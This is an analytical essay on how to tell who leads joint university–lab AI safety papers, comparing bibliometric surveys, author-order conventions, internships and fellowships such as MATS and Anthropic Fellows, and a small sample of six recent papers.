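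In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) picked one author at random from each paper at ACL 2022, a major NLP conference, and searched for their CVs. Of the 681 authors they kept, 30% worked at a company. The sample covers all the conference's papers, including purely academic ones, so it doesn't give the mix of authors on joint university–company papers.

Liang and colleagues found that papers with an academic first and a company researcher last grew faster in number than papers with the reverse order. Headcount alone can't explain this. On a team of *n* authors, including *a* academics and *c* company researchers, random ordering gives both arrangements the same probability, *ac*/(*n*(*n* − 1)). This is true of every possible team, as the two middle columns of the table illustrate, so under random ordering the two kinds of paper would be about equally common every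 year and grow at the same rate. Unless papers with a company researcher first and an academic last started well ahead, they are now the less common kind.

Career stage could easily produce this imbalance. Liang and colleagues divided researchers on joint papers into a junior and a senior group by citation record and years since first publication. The junior academics had been publishing for about four years on average and the junior company researchers for about seven, while the senior researchers on both sides averaged close to 20. So an academic is more likely to be the most junior person on the team, and the custom of putting a student first, as Ramdas does, would favour universities whether or not they had started the project.

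This also means the last position may be more informative than the first. Senior academics and senior company researchers have about the same experience, so seniority gives neither side an obvious reason to be listed last more often. A count of last authors that adjusts for each team's mix of university and company authors would come closer to measuring which side usually supervises.

Many of the academic first authors may have been working inside the company when they wrote the paper. All of these datasets count an intern who lists only a university as an academic, and internships are common. Abdalla and colleagues found that 74% of the student authors with available information had held a company internship or won a company scholarship. That figure covers the students' whole careers, so it doesn't show how many wrote their conference paper as interns, but it is high enough that the label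 "academic" is doubtful for some of the 80%.

Yamauchi and Katsurai also looked at whether joint papers differ in content from papers without a company author. They trained a language model to tell the two apart by their abstracts. With equal numbers of each, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 49% for random guessing. They take this to mean that the content differs little. This is only weak evidence that companies don't impose their own topics on joint projects, because the test would give the same result if companies and universities were interested in the same topics anyway, or if companies had already influenced what academics work on by themselves.

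### Do these figures apply to frontier labs?

Most of the companies in the 80% figure are not the ones that matter for AI safety. In Yamauchi and Katsurai's data, Microsoft Research Asia appears on 612 joint papers and the Chinese company Alibaba on 544, compared with 98 for Meta and 57 for Google. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten most frequent companies. Nine of the ten most frequent academic institutions are listed as Chinese, led by Zhejiang University, Tsinghua University and Peking University, and the other is Carnegie Mellon. The 80% figure may partly reflect any special arrangements Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba have for working with students at these universities.

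Still, the share of academic first authors doesn't seem to depend on one company. Alibaba was absent from the yearly lists of leading institutions before 2019 and then came top that year, with 90 joint papers, yet the share stayed at about 80%. The 77% from Chen and colleagues' data also comes from a field with a different set of companies, NLP, where Microsoft, IBM and Google's parent, Alphabet, have the most authors, according to Abdalla and colleagues. They searched only for the 100 largest technology companies on a New York Stock Exchange list, which leaves out OpenAI. A share of around 80% therefore looks like a fairly general feature of joint AI papers up to the early 2020s.

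This pattern may not hold for frontier labs today. A student can run experiments on a public model from a university, but an employee may have to run them if the model is unreleased, which would move first authorship towards the lab. The growth of internships and fellowships could have the opposite effect, since these bring in junior researchers who may still list a university as their affiliation. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and both may differ between safety papers and other AI papers.

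The age of the data is perhaps the bigger problem. Liang and colleagues studied papers up to 2020, before Anthropic existed, and Chen and colleagues studied papers up to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Yamauchi and Katsurai go up to 2023, and no count of author positions on joint AI papers appears to go further. Meanwhile, the number of joint papers has grown quickly. By Maganur and Kejriwal's corrected figures, about 62% of the joint preprints from 2021 to 2025 came out in 2024 and 2025.

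## What do surveys of AI safety papers show about who leads joint work?

Surveys of AI safety papers suggest that labs contribute to many more papers than they lead. In a 2026 survey of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences, Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 safety papers but led only 42 of them. That gap depends on how the survey defines leadership, and other surveys use quite different rules. None of them reports who is listed first and last on joint safety papers.

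### The 2026 conference survey

The survey covers all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those from NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used titles and abstracts to classify each paper as AI safety or one of three other classes. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, including nine from 2019 and 999 from 2026. The largest safety topic was interpretability, the study of how models work internally, with 657 papers.

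The researchers then looked for the organisations behind the safety papers, using the full text of about 2,300 of them:

1. A program searched the first page and the acknowledgments for names on a hand-picked list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders.
2. A language model checked each match and decided whether it was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention.
3. The model also picked a primary organisation for the paper, meaning the one presumed to have led the work.

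About 600 papers had a confirmed link to something on the list. The fellowship MATS was the primary organisation on the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Counting every paper on which an organisation has an author puts the labs at the top, with 107 papers for DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. The researchers explain that lab staff often coauthor and mentor work that other organisations lead.

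DeepMind ranked third by primary organisation, so OpenAI and Anthropic can each have led at most 42 papers. That is 57% of the papers OpenAI appears on and 82% of Anthropic's, so we can learn something from the limit about OpenAI but very little about Anthropic.

DeepMind was the primary organisation on 42 of its 107 papers, or 39%. That percentage doesn't measure how often DeepMind leads its joint work with universities, and universities did not necessarily lead the other 61% of the papers.

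The 107 papers are not all joint papers. Some may have only DeepMind authors, and others may be collaborations with nonprofits or other companies. DeepMind could therefore have led well under or well over 39% of the joint papers. If 20 of the 42 papers it led had no outside authors, and every other paper had a university author, it would have led 22 of 87 joint papers, or 25%. If instead all 42 had a university author, but 25 of the other 65 did not, it would have led 42 of 82, or 51%.

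Universities didn't necessarily lead the 65 papers that DeepMind didn't lead, since MATS or another lab may have led some of them. The list of organisations also can't include most universities, because far more than 600 papers would have matched if it did. So we can use the survey to identify papers that DeepMind contributed to without leading, but we can't use it to count how many of those a professor's research group led.

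The researchers also estimate that the survey missed about 10% of affiliations, partly because they searched only the first page and the first part of the acknowledgments. If it missed DeepMind's papers at that rate, the true number would be about 119 rather than 107.

Restricting the survey to conferences probably matters more, because it leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, which the researchers say make up a large part of safety work. Students and professors have strong career reasons to publish at these conferences, while a lab can post a report on its own website. The survey may therefore overstate the share of the field's joint work that academics lead. It also includes very little work on some topics. Of its 2,328 papers, nine concern AI control, which is about limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to cause some. Five concern "model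 organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them.

Papers with lab authors are a small minority even at these conferences. The three labs' totals add up to 232, about a tenth of the papers with full text, and that sum counts any paper with authors from two of the labs twice.

### A stricter test for companies

A company counts as the primary organisation only if its authors lead the paper. The researchers say, for example, that a single DeepMind author among university authors would not be enough. They don't say whether "lead" means having the first author, the last author or most of the authors. These criteria would point to the same organisation on many papers, but not on a student's paper with a lab supervisor as last author.

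The researchers acknowledge that they used a looser test for other organisations. They credited some papers to Mila because one of its members had coauthored or mentored the work, which would not have been enough for DeepMind or Anthropic. They add that the labs' shares would rise significantly if secondary authors counted for the labs too.

The top ranking is therefore fragile. If the looser test credited DeepMind with leading just seven of its other 65 papers, about one in nine, DeepMind would overtake MATS, and the survey's headline result would be that a lab leads more safety papers than any other organisation.

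The survey applies its loosest standard to fellowships, counting one as a paper's host if the acknowledgments mention it. This is reasonable because fellows often list another affiliation, and their fellowship would otherwise go uncounted. But if a MATS fellow writes a paper under a DeepMind mentor who is listed last, the survey will probably credit MATS, and a reader interested in supervision would also need to know about the mentor.

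These choices all lower the labs' primary counts relative to those of Mila and MATS. DeepMind's 42 is probably a cautious estimate of the papers it clearly led, excluding an unknown number of others that its staff supervised as last authors.

### Surveys of what labs publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examines which safety topics Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were working on. It covers 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Each paper either appeared on one of the companies' websites or was on arXiv and had both certain safety terms in its title and a first author who listed one of the companies as an affiliation.

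This rule is a sensible way to find research "strongly associated" with a lab, which was the survey's aim, but it makes the sample poor evidence of who leads joint papers. Every joint paper found through arXiv has a lab first author, because the rule excluded the others. If lab staff usually came first in the 80 papers, that would mostly reflect the rule.

The website route, by contrast, can admit a paper by a university student if the lab chose to post it, so inclusion depends on what the lab publicizes. Delaney and colleagues accepted whatever a company called a paper, including Anthropic's regular "Circuits Updates", which another lab might have treated as blog posts. A reader who compared an early version of the data with DeepMind's interpretability work from the period found that about half of that work was missing. Most of the missing papers had neither a link on the company's website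 nor the right words in the title.

The arXiv route also made the set much larger. The original release, summarised in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* on the website of IAPS, the think tank behind the study, had 61 papers. Correcting a code error that had left out some arXiv papers brought the total to 80. If nothing else changed, about a quarter of the final set is there because of a lab first author.

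Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling untrusted AI systems or on multi-agent safety (risks from interactions between AI systems). A doctoral student's paper on either topic with two DeepMind coauthors would not have been counted unless DeepMind had posted it. The zeros are evidence that labs weren't leading or advertising such papers, but weaker evidence that lab staff weren't working on them.

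A later list of companies' safety papers from 2023 and 2024, based partly on this one, mostly left out collaborations with outside researchers, including those through MATS. Its compiler had no settled policy for handling them and considered this a serious flaw. The problem is hard for anyone comparing labs, because they must decide whether to give a lab full, partial or no credit for a joint paper.

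### Dividing the credit equally

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, all with authors at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, a broad category that includes privacy, bias and performance testing.

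An institution with *m* of a paper's *n* authors receives *m*/*n* of the credit for it, regardless of author order. On a ten-author paper, a lab with one author gets a tenth of the credit whether that person ran every experiment, supervised the whole project or commented on a draft.

Dividing credit equally among authors means nobody has to guess who led. But the Canadian funding applicants' private estimates showed that equal division poorly matches how people share work in practice. Fractional credit is better understood as a measure of how many people each side supplied.

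Dividing the credit reduces the universities' total from 795 safety papers to 438 and the companies' from 383 to 255, which raises the companies' share of the combined total from 33% to 37%. This increase is weak evidence about leadership, since it could happen only because university authors write more often with people at institutions outside the study.

The number of joint papers is also unclear. The unadjusted totals, 795 and 383, add up to 1,178, the reported number of papers. If each paper with both university and company authors had counted once on each side, the sum would be higher. So either there were no such papers, or each counted on only one side, or the total of 1,178 counts some papers twice.

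Strauss and colleagues report "surprisingly little" coauthorship between the two groups but give no number. The finding deserves some caution for two reasons. First, it covers only their eleven institutions, so a paper by Anthropic and Oxford would not count as a collaboration between the groups. Second, their main database, OpenAlex, contained no papers from Anthropic. They filled the gap from Anthropic's website and from the set Delaney and colleagues had assembled, which favours papers that the lab led or chose to post. A Berkeley paper with one Anthropic author in the middle could easily have entered the data as only a Berkeley paper.

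Authors with two affiliations cause another problem, because each author counts for only one institution, and one of the eleven takes priority over any institution outside the eleven. If a professor at Oxford also works part-time at DeepMind and lists both, DeepMind gets all of that professor's credit. A lab likewise gets all the credit for an intern who lists both the lab and a university outside the six.

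*Still a drop in the bucket*, a much larger count from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most, but the count doesn't divide credit for joint papers or identify who led them. ETO defines safety very broadly, and "Google" is a much bigger organisation than Google DeepMind, so the ranking is weak evidence about frontier labs.

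Still, Google or Google DeepMind ranks first in ETO's count, first among the labs in the conference survey's count of all authors, and ahead of each of the six universities in the fractional count by Strauss and colleagues. It falls to third only when someone tries to judge who led each paper, using a stricter rule for companies.

### Who writes with whom

Social science doctoral students at Columbia University mapped the connections between 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, using 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They found that universities were the most central institutions and described the labs as surprisingly insular, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers in the sample.

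In their map of institutions, two institutions are connected if their researchers have written a paper together. If one has *a* authors on the paper and the other has *b*, the connection has a strength of

ln(1 + *ab*).

With five authors from each side, the result is ln 26, or about 3.3. With nine authors from one side and one from the other, it is ln 10, or about 2.3. Which side's author is listed first does not affect the result.

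The ranking uses eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions with strong connections to other well-connected institutions. A university could therefore rank highly by supplying middle authors to many large collaborations without leading any of them. Papers written entirely by a lab's own staff don't raise its rank, because only papers with more than one institution create connections. The labs' low rank suggests that they do a lot of work by themselves, but it isn't evidence of who leads when they work with others.

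The students also calculated an assortativity of 0.087 for the map of institutions, which makes the labs look less isolated. Assortativity would be 1 if institutions connected only with others of the same type, and about 0 if type made no difference. So when institutions in this sample work together, they do so across the boundary between universities, companies and nonprofits nearly as often as chance would predict. Maganur and Kejriwal found far fewer joint AI papers than chance would predict, but their calculation included papers from within a single sector, many presumably from a single institution.

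Fewer than 10% of the authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most had changed jobs in mid-career rather than moved from graduate school to a company or nonprofit. This makes it harder to sort papers into university and lab work, because the people most likely to connect the two are also the ones whose affiliations change over time.

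The choice of papers probably affects all of these results. The students picked them by hand to represent what the field regards as its canon, starting from landmark papers and checking their selection against four reading lists. A reader pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole sample. The reader added that fellowships draw mentors from other institutions, which might make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that this was possible, since fellows may list their graduate programmes, and said they would check.

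Co-authorship networks can also leave out junior researchers altogether. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences to see how often safety researchers write with AI ethics researchers. They grouped authors by field, not by employer, so their results don't directly show how labs and universities work together. Adapting their method to study this would be a problem because they removed all authors with only one paper in the set, which reduced 20,690 authors to 4,564. They did this because the network was otherwise too sparse to analyse. The 78% they removed probably included many students and fellows on their first safety paper, the people most likely to be first authors on joint work.

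### One paper under each rule

In an invented example, an interpretability paper has five authors. The first is a doctoral student at Berkeley and the last is a senior DeepMind researcher. Between them, in order, are a second Berkeley student, a DeepMind engineer and the students' professor. ICML accepts the paper and the students post it on arXiv, but DeepMind doesn't put it on its website. The paper meets each survey's other conditions, such as dates and topic.

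| Rule | How it treats the paper | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, any author | Counts for DeepMind | Removing both DeepMind authors |
| Conference survey, primary organisation | Probably not DeepMind | Thanking MATS for hosting the project, which would probably make MATS primary |
| Delaney and colleagues | Leaves it out | The first author also listing DeepMind, or DeepMind posting the paper |
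| Strauss and colleagues | 0.6 of a paper for Berkeley, 0.4 for DeepMind | Adding or removing an author |
| Columbia network | A connection of strength ln 7, about 1.9, between Berkeley and DeepMind | Adding or removing an author |
| Roytburg and Miller | Records the field and ignores employers | Nothing about employers; the first author drops out of the author network if this is their only paper |
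| Yamauchi and Katsurai, for AI papers in general | A joint paper with an academic first author | Putting a DeepMind author first |

Now suppose the engineer had done most of the work and was listed first, and the professor had supervised it and was listed last. The fractional count and the Columbia network would give the same results as before, although the project would be very different. Delaney and colleagues would now include the paper. The conference survey might classify DeepMind as the primary organisation, but it might not, because three of the five authors would still be at Berkeley.

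The conference survey is the only one of these that attempts to identify who led each paper, and it lists a single organisation for each. In the original version of the example, a Berkeley student did the work and a DeepMind researcher may have supervised it, so listing either organisation alone would leave something out. Recording the first and last authors' institutions separately would keep both. The survey's data are public, so someone could do this for those of the 107 DeepMind papers that have a university author.

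## How can an intern's or fellow's paper be told from a university student's?

Author order can't distinguish a lab intern's paper from a university student's if both list only a university. Yamauchi and Katsurai found an academic first author on roughly 80% of joint AI papers, and many of those may be interns' papers. Other details in a paper sometimes reveal an internship, but each fails often enough that a reader should look for more than one.

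### How an internship leads to a paper

The host team often has a project in mind before the student arrives. Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Fall 2026* (2026), a job advertisement from July, offers doctoral students places on research projects "aligned to company priorities in scientific advancement", and applications close early if all the projects are full. Applicants must be enrolled at a university, and Google considers them for teams in Google DeepMind, Google Research and other parts of the company. According to Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program*, students stay for 12 to 24 weeks and spend at least four days a week at a Google office with their host team.

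Google also hires research interns, who seem to get more say in what they work on. Google's *Research Intern, PhD, Summer 2027* (2026) is for students in the second-to-last year of their degree, and the first duty listed is to "develop and execute a research agenda" in 12 to 14 weeks. It's hard to know how much weight to give this line, because the advertisement is standard text for many teams, and places run out when "all available projects" are full, which suggests that the teams already have projects for interns.

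Guo (2019), in *Ph.D. Student Internships*, tells students that companies hire them as interns mainly to advance the agenda of the company's own researchers. Guo, a computing professor who interned in three of the five summers of a doctorate, considers it very rare for an internship to fit the student's dissertation. In *EECS Phd Internships Unveiled*, Gao (2023), then a doctoral student at MIT who had interned at Nvidia and elsewhere, ranks the mentor as the biggest influence on an internship, ahead of the manager and the other interns, because the mentor and the intern talk every day. Gao advises students with a strong preference about their topic to raise it early, since it is hard to change projects halfway through.

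Guo and Gao write from personal experience, and neither writes about AI safety. They say the company usually chooses the topic and a company researcher supervises, while the intern does much of the hands-on work. An intern in the company's office presumably also uses its computers, and may have access to models that nobody outside the company can use. If a paper reports experiments on the inner workings of an unreleased model, at least one author was probably working inside the lab. That author may not be the student, since a coauthor on the lab's staff could have run the experiments.

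A student's academic advisor can become a coauthor on an internship paper in several ways. Gao mentions that internship and university work may align if the advisor already collaborates with the internship manager, which would make the advisor an obvious coauthor. The student may also continue the project after returning to the university, and the advisor may then supervise the last few months.

ScholarDue (2026), a careers advice site and therefore a weak source, says the standard author order at top industry labs is the intern first, then the rest of the team, and the manager last. It adds that some labs welcome the intern's university advisor as an author if the work fits the intern's thesis, while others have policies against adding outsiders. If that is right, a professor's absence from the author list may reflect the lab's policy rather than how much the professor helped.

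Residents in OpenAI's *Residency 2026*, a six-month programme, are full-time employees rather than interns, and they work in the company's research teams under senior mentors. They would presumably list OpenAI as their affiliation, so a paper with one of these trainees as first author would look staff-led.

### Terms that fix the order in advance

A supervisor at Monash University in Australia publishes terms for doctoral students who want to take an internship. On any paper from the internship, the student must be the first author, Monash must be the first institution, and the university supervisors must be coauthors. The student must negotiate any specific author-order requirements at the interview. The supervisor also meets regularly with the student during the internship, partly so that everyone's contributions are clear.

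These terms make the first name much less informative. Author order is evidence of who did the work only if the order would probably have been different had someone else done it. Suppose, using invented percentages, that without any terms interns come first on 90% of the projects where they did most of the work and on 30% of the projects where they didn't. Seeing an intern's name first would then triple the odds that the intern did most of the work. Under the supervisor's terms, the intern comes first on 100% of projects either way, so seeing the intern's name first doesn't change the odds.

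The student may still have done most of the work. A host who knows that the student must be first author has a good reason to offer a project the student can carry out, and a student bound by the terms has a reason to turn down a project where they would only be helping. The terms may therefore make it more common for the first author to have done most of the work. A reader who didn't know about the terms would be right about those papers but too confident about the rest.

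The other two requirements weaken the evidence from affiliations and the advisor's name. Monash would be listed as the first institution even if the student did all the work at the lab, on the lab's computers. The professor would be a coauthor whether they had shaped the project or just kept in touch. The last place is still negotiable, so it could go to either the professor or the host.

One supervisor's terms can't show how common such terms are. This supervisor may be unusually strict, or may have written down what others agree on in conversation. ScholarDue advises interns to discuss authorship in the first week, and the fellowships described below tell applicants to expect a first-author paper. Agreeing on the first author in advance is probably not rare, but nobody seems to have counted how many teams do it.

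### Signs in the paper

The clearest sign of an internship is a footnote beside the student's name, such as "work done while at Google DeepMind", but many interns may not add one. Abdalla and colleagues used CVs in their study of NLP researchers partly because few authors report funding or employment in their acknowledgments, and there is no obvious reason to expect internship footnotes to be more complete. A missing footnote is therefore only weak evidence that the student wasn't an intern.

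A graduate who did the research at a university and then joined a lab may list the lab as their affiliation and add "work done while at" the university. A program that searches for this phrase without checking which institution follows it would misclassify the graduate as an intern.

Affiliations are harder to interpret because universities have different rules about them. Under Imperial College London's *Guidance for research degree students on the use of the Imperial affiliation* (November 2025), the supervisor decides whether research is part of the student's degree. If it is, the student should list Imperial; otherwise the student must not, and should name the organisation that supported the work.

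Suppose two doctoral students, one from Imperial and one from the Monash supervisor's group, do the same kind of internship at the same lab. The Imperial supervisor decides that the project is not part of the degree, so the Imperial student lists only the lab, while the Monash student lists Monash first. A survey would record one paper with a lab first author and one with a university first author, even though the two papers differ only in the universities' paperwork.

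If students follow Imperial's rule, an Imperial affiliation at least shows that a supervisor accepted the work as part of the degree. It doesn't rule out an internship, since a project at a lab can also form part of a thesis. Under *What constitutes a Research Internship*, Monash University recognises an internship only if it relates directly to the student's doctoral research or benefits it. If internships rarely fit the dissertation, as Guo believes, a reader could try to identify an intern's paper by comparing its topic with the student's thesis. This check is less reliable at Monash, where the two should be related anyway.

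A student who lists both a university and a lab is more likely to have been an intern than one who lists only a university. Even so, the paper may have nothing to do with the internship. Himanshu, a master's student in physics on a paid internship at a company, asked on an academic forum whether to add the company to a paper written with outside collaborators on an unrelated topic. If Himanshu had added it, readers could easily have mistaken the paper for the company's project. This is probably common, because students don't stop their university work when an internship begins. Gao, for example, set aside about an hour each weekday morning for university projects before turning to the internship.

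The order of the two affiliations adds little evidence. It would be meaningful if everyone followed Imperial, which advises students with several affiliations to display the main one prominently, but the Monash supervisor's terms put the university first whichever is the main one. A program that reads only the top of a paper can also miss an affiliation, because IOP Publishing, a publisher of physics journals, prints any affiliation added after acceptance as a footnote.

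An email address at a lab suggests that the author was working there around the time of submission. But a purely academic project could also carry one if a student joined a lab after doing the work. Imperial expects former students to list Imperial as the main affiliation for work they did there, but lets them also give their current contact details. Mistaking an intern's paper for a university student's is probably more common. Interns have a good reason to give their university address, since the company one will probably stop working soon after they leave.

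Acknowledgments are most useful if they name an internship or fellowship. IOP Publishing suggests that authors use them to explain where the work took place. Thanks to a lab for computing credits or model access are much less helpful, because a university group that received either would write the same thing.

Readers can also look outside the paper, for example at the student's CV, but this is less reliable than it sounds. To check their data, Abdalla and colleagues had a second person look up 20 authors. The two searchers agreed 71% of the time on whether an author had interned at a company, and only 43% of the time on exactly which companies. Most disagreements arose because one searcher had found information that the other had missed. A CV also shows only that the student was at the lab, so readers need to check that the dates fit the paper, which may have come out many months after the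 work was done. Emailing the first author would probably settle more cases than any of these signs.

### Fellowships

Unlike an intern, a fellow usually doesn't work for the lab, even if a lab researcher supervises the project. MATS, for example, is an independent programme in which fellows do 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research with mentors. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. The mentors for its winter 2027 programme include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the fellows' funding comes through MATS, which offers them $6,400 a month for living expenses and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects.

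The mentor's influence on the topic varies. One large group of MATS mentors, now called the Anthropic Stream, has used the following procedure:

1. Anthropic holds a session at which dozens of researchers, from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations, pitch projects they would like to see done.
2. The fellows spend about a week trying out projects and then submit their preferences.
3. In the second week, each fellow receives a project. The person who pitched it becomes the primary mentor and the main decision-maker at key milestones.

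Fellows can pitch their own projects, so the idea doesn't always come from a mentor. Some MATS mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow, while others choose a topic with the fellow.

MATS tells applicants to the Anthropic Stream that fellows often receive further funding and mentorship to finish their projects, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper". The mentor and the fellow therefore share an expectation about who will be first author before they have chosen a project. The statement doesn't cover the last author, who could be the lab mentor or, if the fellow is a doctoral student, the student's advisor.

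Anthropic runs a similar programme. When it announced the first group, of 10 to 15 people starting in March 2025, it said that fellows would not officially be its employees and that it wanted each of them to produce a first-author or co-first-author paper. Anthropic now counts more than 200 fellows, and over 65% of them, at least 130 people, have published work from their fellowship. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose a project and shape it with them over four months. In the job description for the groups starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic gives mentors a larger role, saying that they "will lead projects".

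Fellows' experiments may look just like a university group's, so a reader can't rule out a lab supervisor just because a paper uses only public models. Anthropic expects its 2026 fellows to work mainly with open-source models and public APIs, which let outsiders use a company's models, and gives them about $15,000 a month for computing. OpenAI (2026) began its own Safety Fellowship in September. Its fellows have OpenAI researchers as mentors and receive API credits, but they have no access to the company's internal systems.

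Fellows can also reasonably list their affiliation in several ways. Many are students, including 48% of participants in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, and a student on a fellowship for a few months may still think of the university as their institution. Anthropic has accepted fellows who were taking courses at the same time, if they could spend 40 hours a week on research. In such cases, the university affiliation is accurate but may have little to do with the project.

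Other fellows list the programme as their affiliation, since it funded the work and perhaps provided the office. An automatic system that classifies research institutes as academia and private organisations as industry could put MATS in either category.

A fellow with no university or employer may list no institution or write "independent researcher". Publishers disagree about who may use that label. IOP Publishing allows it for anyone without an institution or company. Cambridge University Press' *Author affiliations* reserves it for work that no institution directly supported with funding, resources or oversight, which would exclude almost every MATS or Anthropic fellow. Neither publisher's rules govern the main machine learning conferences, but the disagreement shows that the label doesn't reliably mean somebody worked without institutional support.

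Some fellows will list the lab as their affiliation, which would make their papers look staff-led. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows later joined the company full-time, and a fellow who joins before their paper comes out may list Anthropic. MATS fellows can extend their stay by 6 to 12 months, which leaves even more time to change jobs before publication.

A reader, or a program that matches place names, could also mistake a fellow's Berkeley address for an affiliation with the University of California, Berkeley. MATS runs most of its main programme in the city of Berkeley but is not part of the university. Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships have workspaces in the city as well, run by an organisation called Constellation.

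The affiliation a fellow lists can decide whether a paper counts as joint. Suppose a fellow is first author on a paper with three Anthropic researchers. If the fellow lists MATS, the paper has no university author and isn't joint. If the fellow is a doctoral student and lists the university, the paper counts as joint and has an academic first author, even though no professor took part and the university may not have known about the project.

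### How much interns could change the count

Suppose that 80 of 100 joint papers have academic first authors, and that a share *q* of those authors were interns on lab projects. Moving the interns' papers into their own group leaves

80 × (1 − *q*)

academic-led papers. This assumes that the other academic first authors were all doing university projects.

| Share of the 80 who were interns | Academic-led | Intern-led | Lab first author |
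|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| A quarter | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Three-eighths | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Half | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Most joint papers would still be academic-led if a quarter were interns, but not if more than three-eighths were. The rows differ only in how many projects universities supervised. In every row, a university student or other academic is first author on 80 papers and probably did most of the hands-on work.

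Fellows who listed a university would reduce the academic-led total further. Some of the 20 lab first authors may be graduates who did the work at a university, which would raise the total by a smaller amount. If two of them were, the 60 in the second row would become 62.

It isn't clear which row is closest to the truth, but a quarter and a half are both believable. Guo puts the average in human–computer interaction and neighbouring fields at one or two summer internships per doctorate. If a summer is three months and a doctorate takes five years, internships take up only 5% to 10% of a student's time. They can still account for a much larger share of joint papers, because papers from internships nearly always have a company coauthor and a student's other papers often don't. Suppose a student writes ten papers, one of them during an internship, and only one of the other nine has a company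 coauthor. The internship then accounts for a tenth of the student's papers but half of the joint ones.

Counting internship footnotes would give only a minimum number of interns. If a survey found these footnotes on 10 of the 80 papers, and half of all interns add one, about 20 papers would be interns' work and 60 would be academic-led. If only a quarter of interns add one, the split would be about 40 and 40. To estimate the share who do, somebody would have to ask a sample of first authors whose papers have no footnote where they did the work.

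## What do the author lists of individual joint safety papers show?

Of the six joint safety papers from 2025 and 2026 discussed below, four have a first author at a university and two have a first author at a lab. Academics probably did most of the hands-on work on those four, which is the usual reading of first authorship. All four also came out of fellowships and have a lab researcher as last author, and three of them don't list that researcher's employer on the front page. None of the six is a clear example of a student working under a professor with some help from a lab.

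### The six papers

A paper could enter the sample if it met four conditions:

1. It came out in 2025 or 2026.
2. It turned up in searches of the preprint site arXiv on interpretability, sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them), scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check), evaluation or generalisation.
3. It had at least one author at a university and at least one at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If the paper gave no employer for an author, another paper from the same year could supply it.
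4. It was not a consensus statement, a survey of open problems, or a paper mainly about control protocols or ways past oversight.

Consensus statements and surveys are poor evidence of who leads a paper because a person named on one may only have contributed a section or endorsed the text. Many more than six papers would meet the four conditions, so the counts below describe only these six.

Four of the papers are about interpretability. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps the characters that a language model can adopt, and identifies a direction in its internal activity that tracks how far it has drifted from its usual assistant character. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measures which sentences in a model's written reasoning most influence what follows. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas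 and colleagues, 2025) shows that a method for comparing a chat model with the base model it came from wrongly labels many concepts as new to the chat model, and tests a version that does this much less often. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and finds no consistent advantage over simpler methods on 113 datasets.

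The other two papers are about chatbot users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined an analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations with a 28-day trial of 981 people.

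The table lists names in printed order, even where a footnote marks that order as random. "University authors" counts only people who list a university affiliation.

| Paper | First author | Last author | University authors | Shared positions | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Lu: MATS, Anthropic Fellows, Oxford | Lindsey: Anthropic | 1 of 5 | None | MATS, Anthropic Fellows |
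| Bogdan and colleagues | Bogdan: Duke | Conmy: none given | 1 of 4 | First and last | MATS |
| Minder and colleagues | Minder: EPFL, ETH Zurich | Nanda: none given | 3 of 5 | First | MATS |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Kantamneni: MIT | Nanda: none given | 3 of 5 | First | MATS |
| Sharma and colleagues | Sharma: Anthropic | Duvenaud: Toronto | 2 of 4 | None | None given |
| Phang and colleagues | Phang: OpenAI | Maes: MIT | 7 of 11 | None | None given |

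None of the front pages has a footnote about an internship, and only Lu and colleagues' paper mentions a fellowship there. Email addresses don't help identify the other fellows. Bogdan and Macar give Gmail addresses, and the remaining MATS papers give university addresses for their first authors. Sharma, who lists Anthropic as an affiliation, also gives a Gmail address.

### Supervisors with no affiliation

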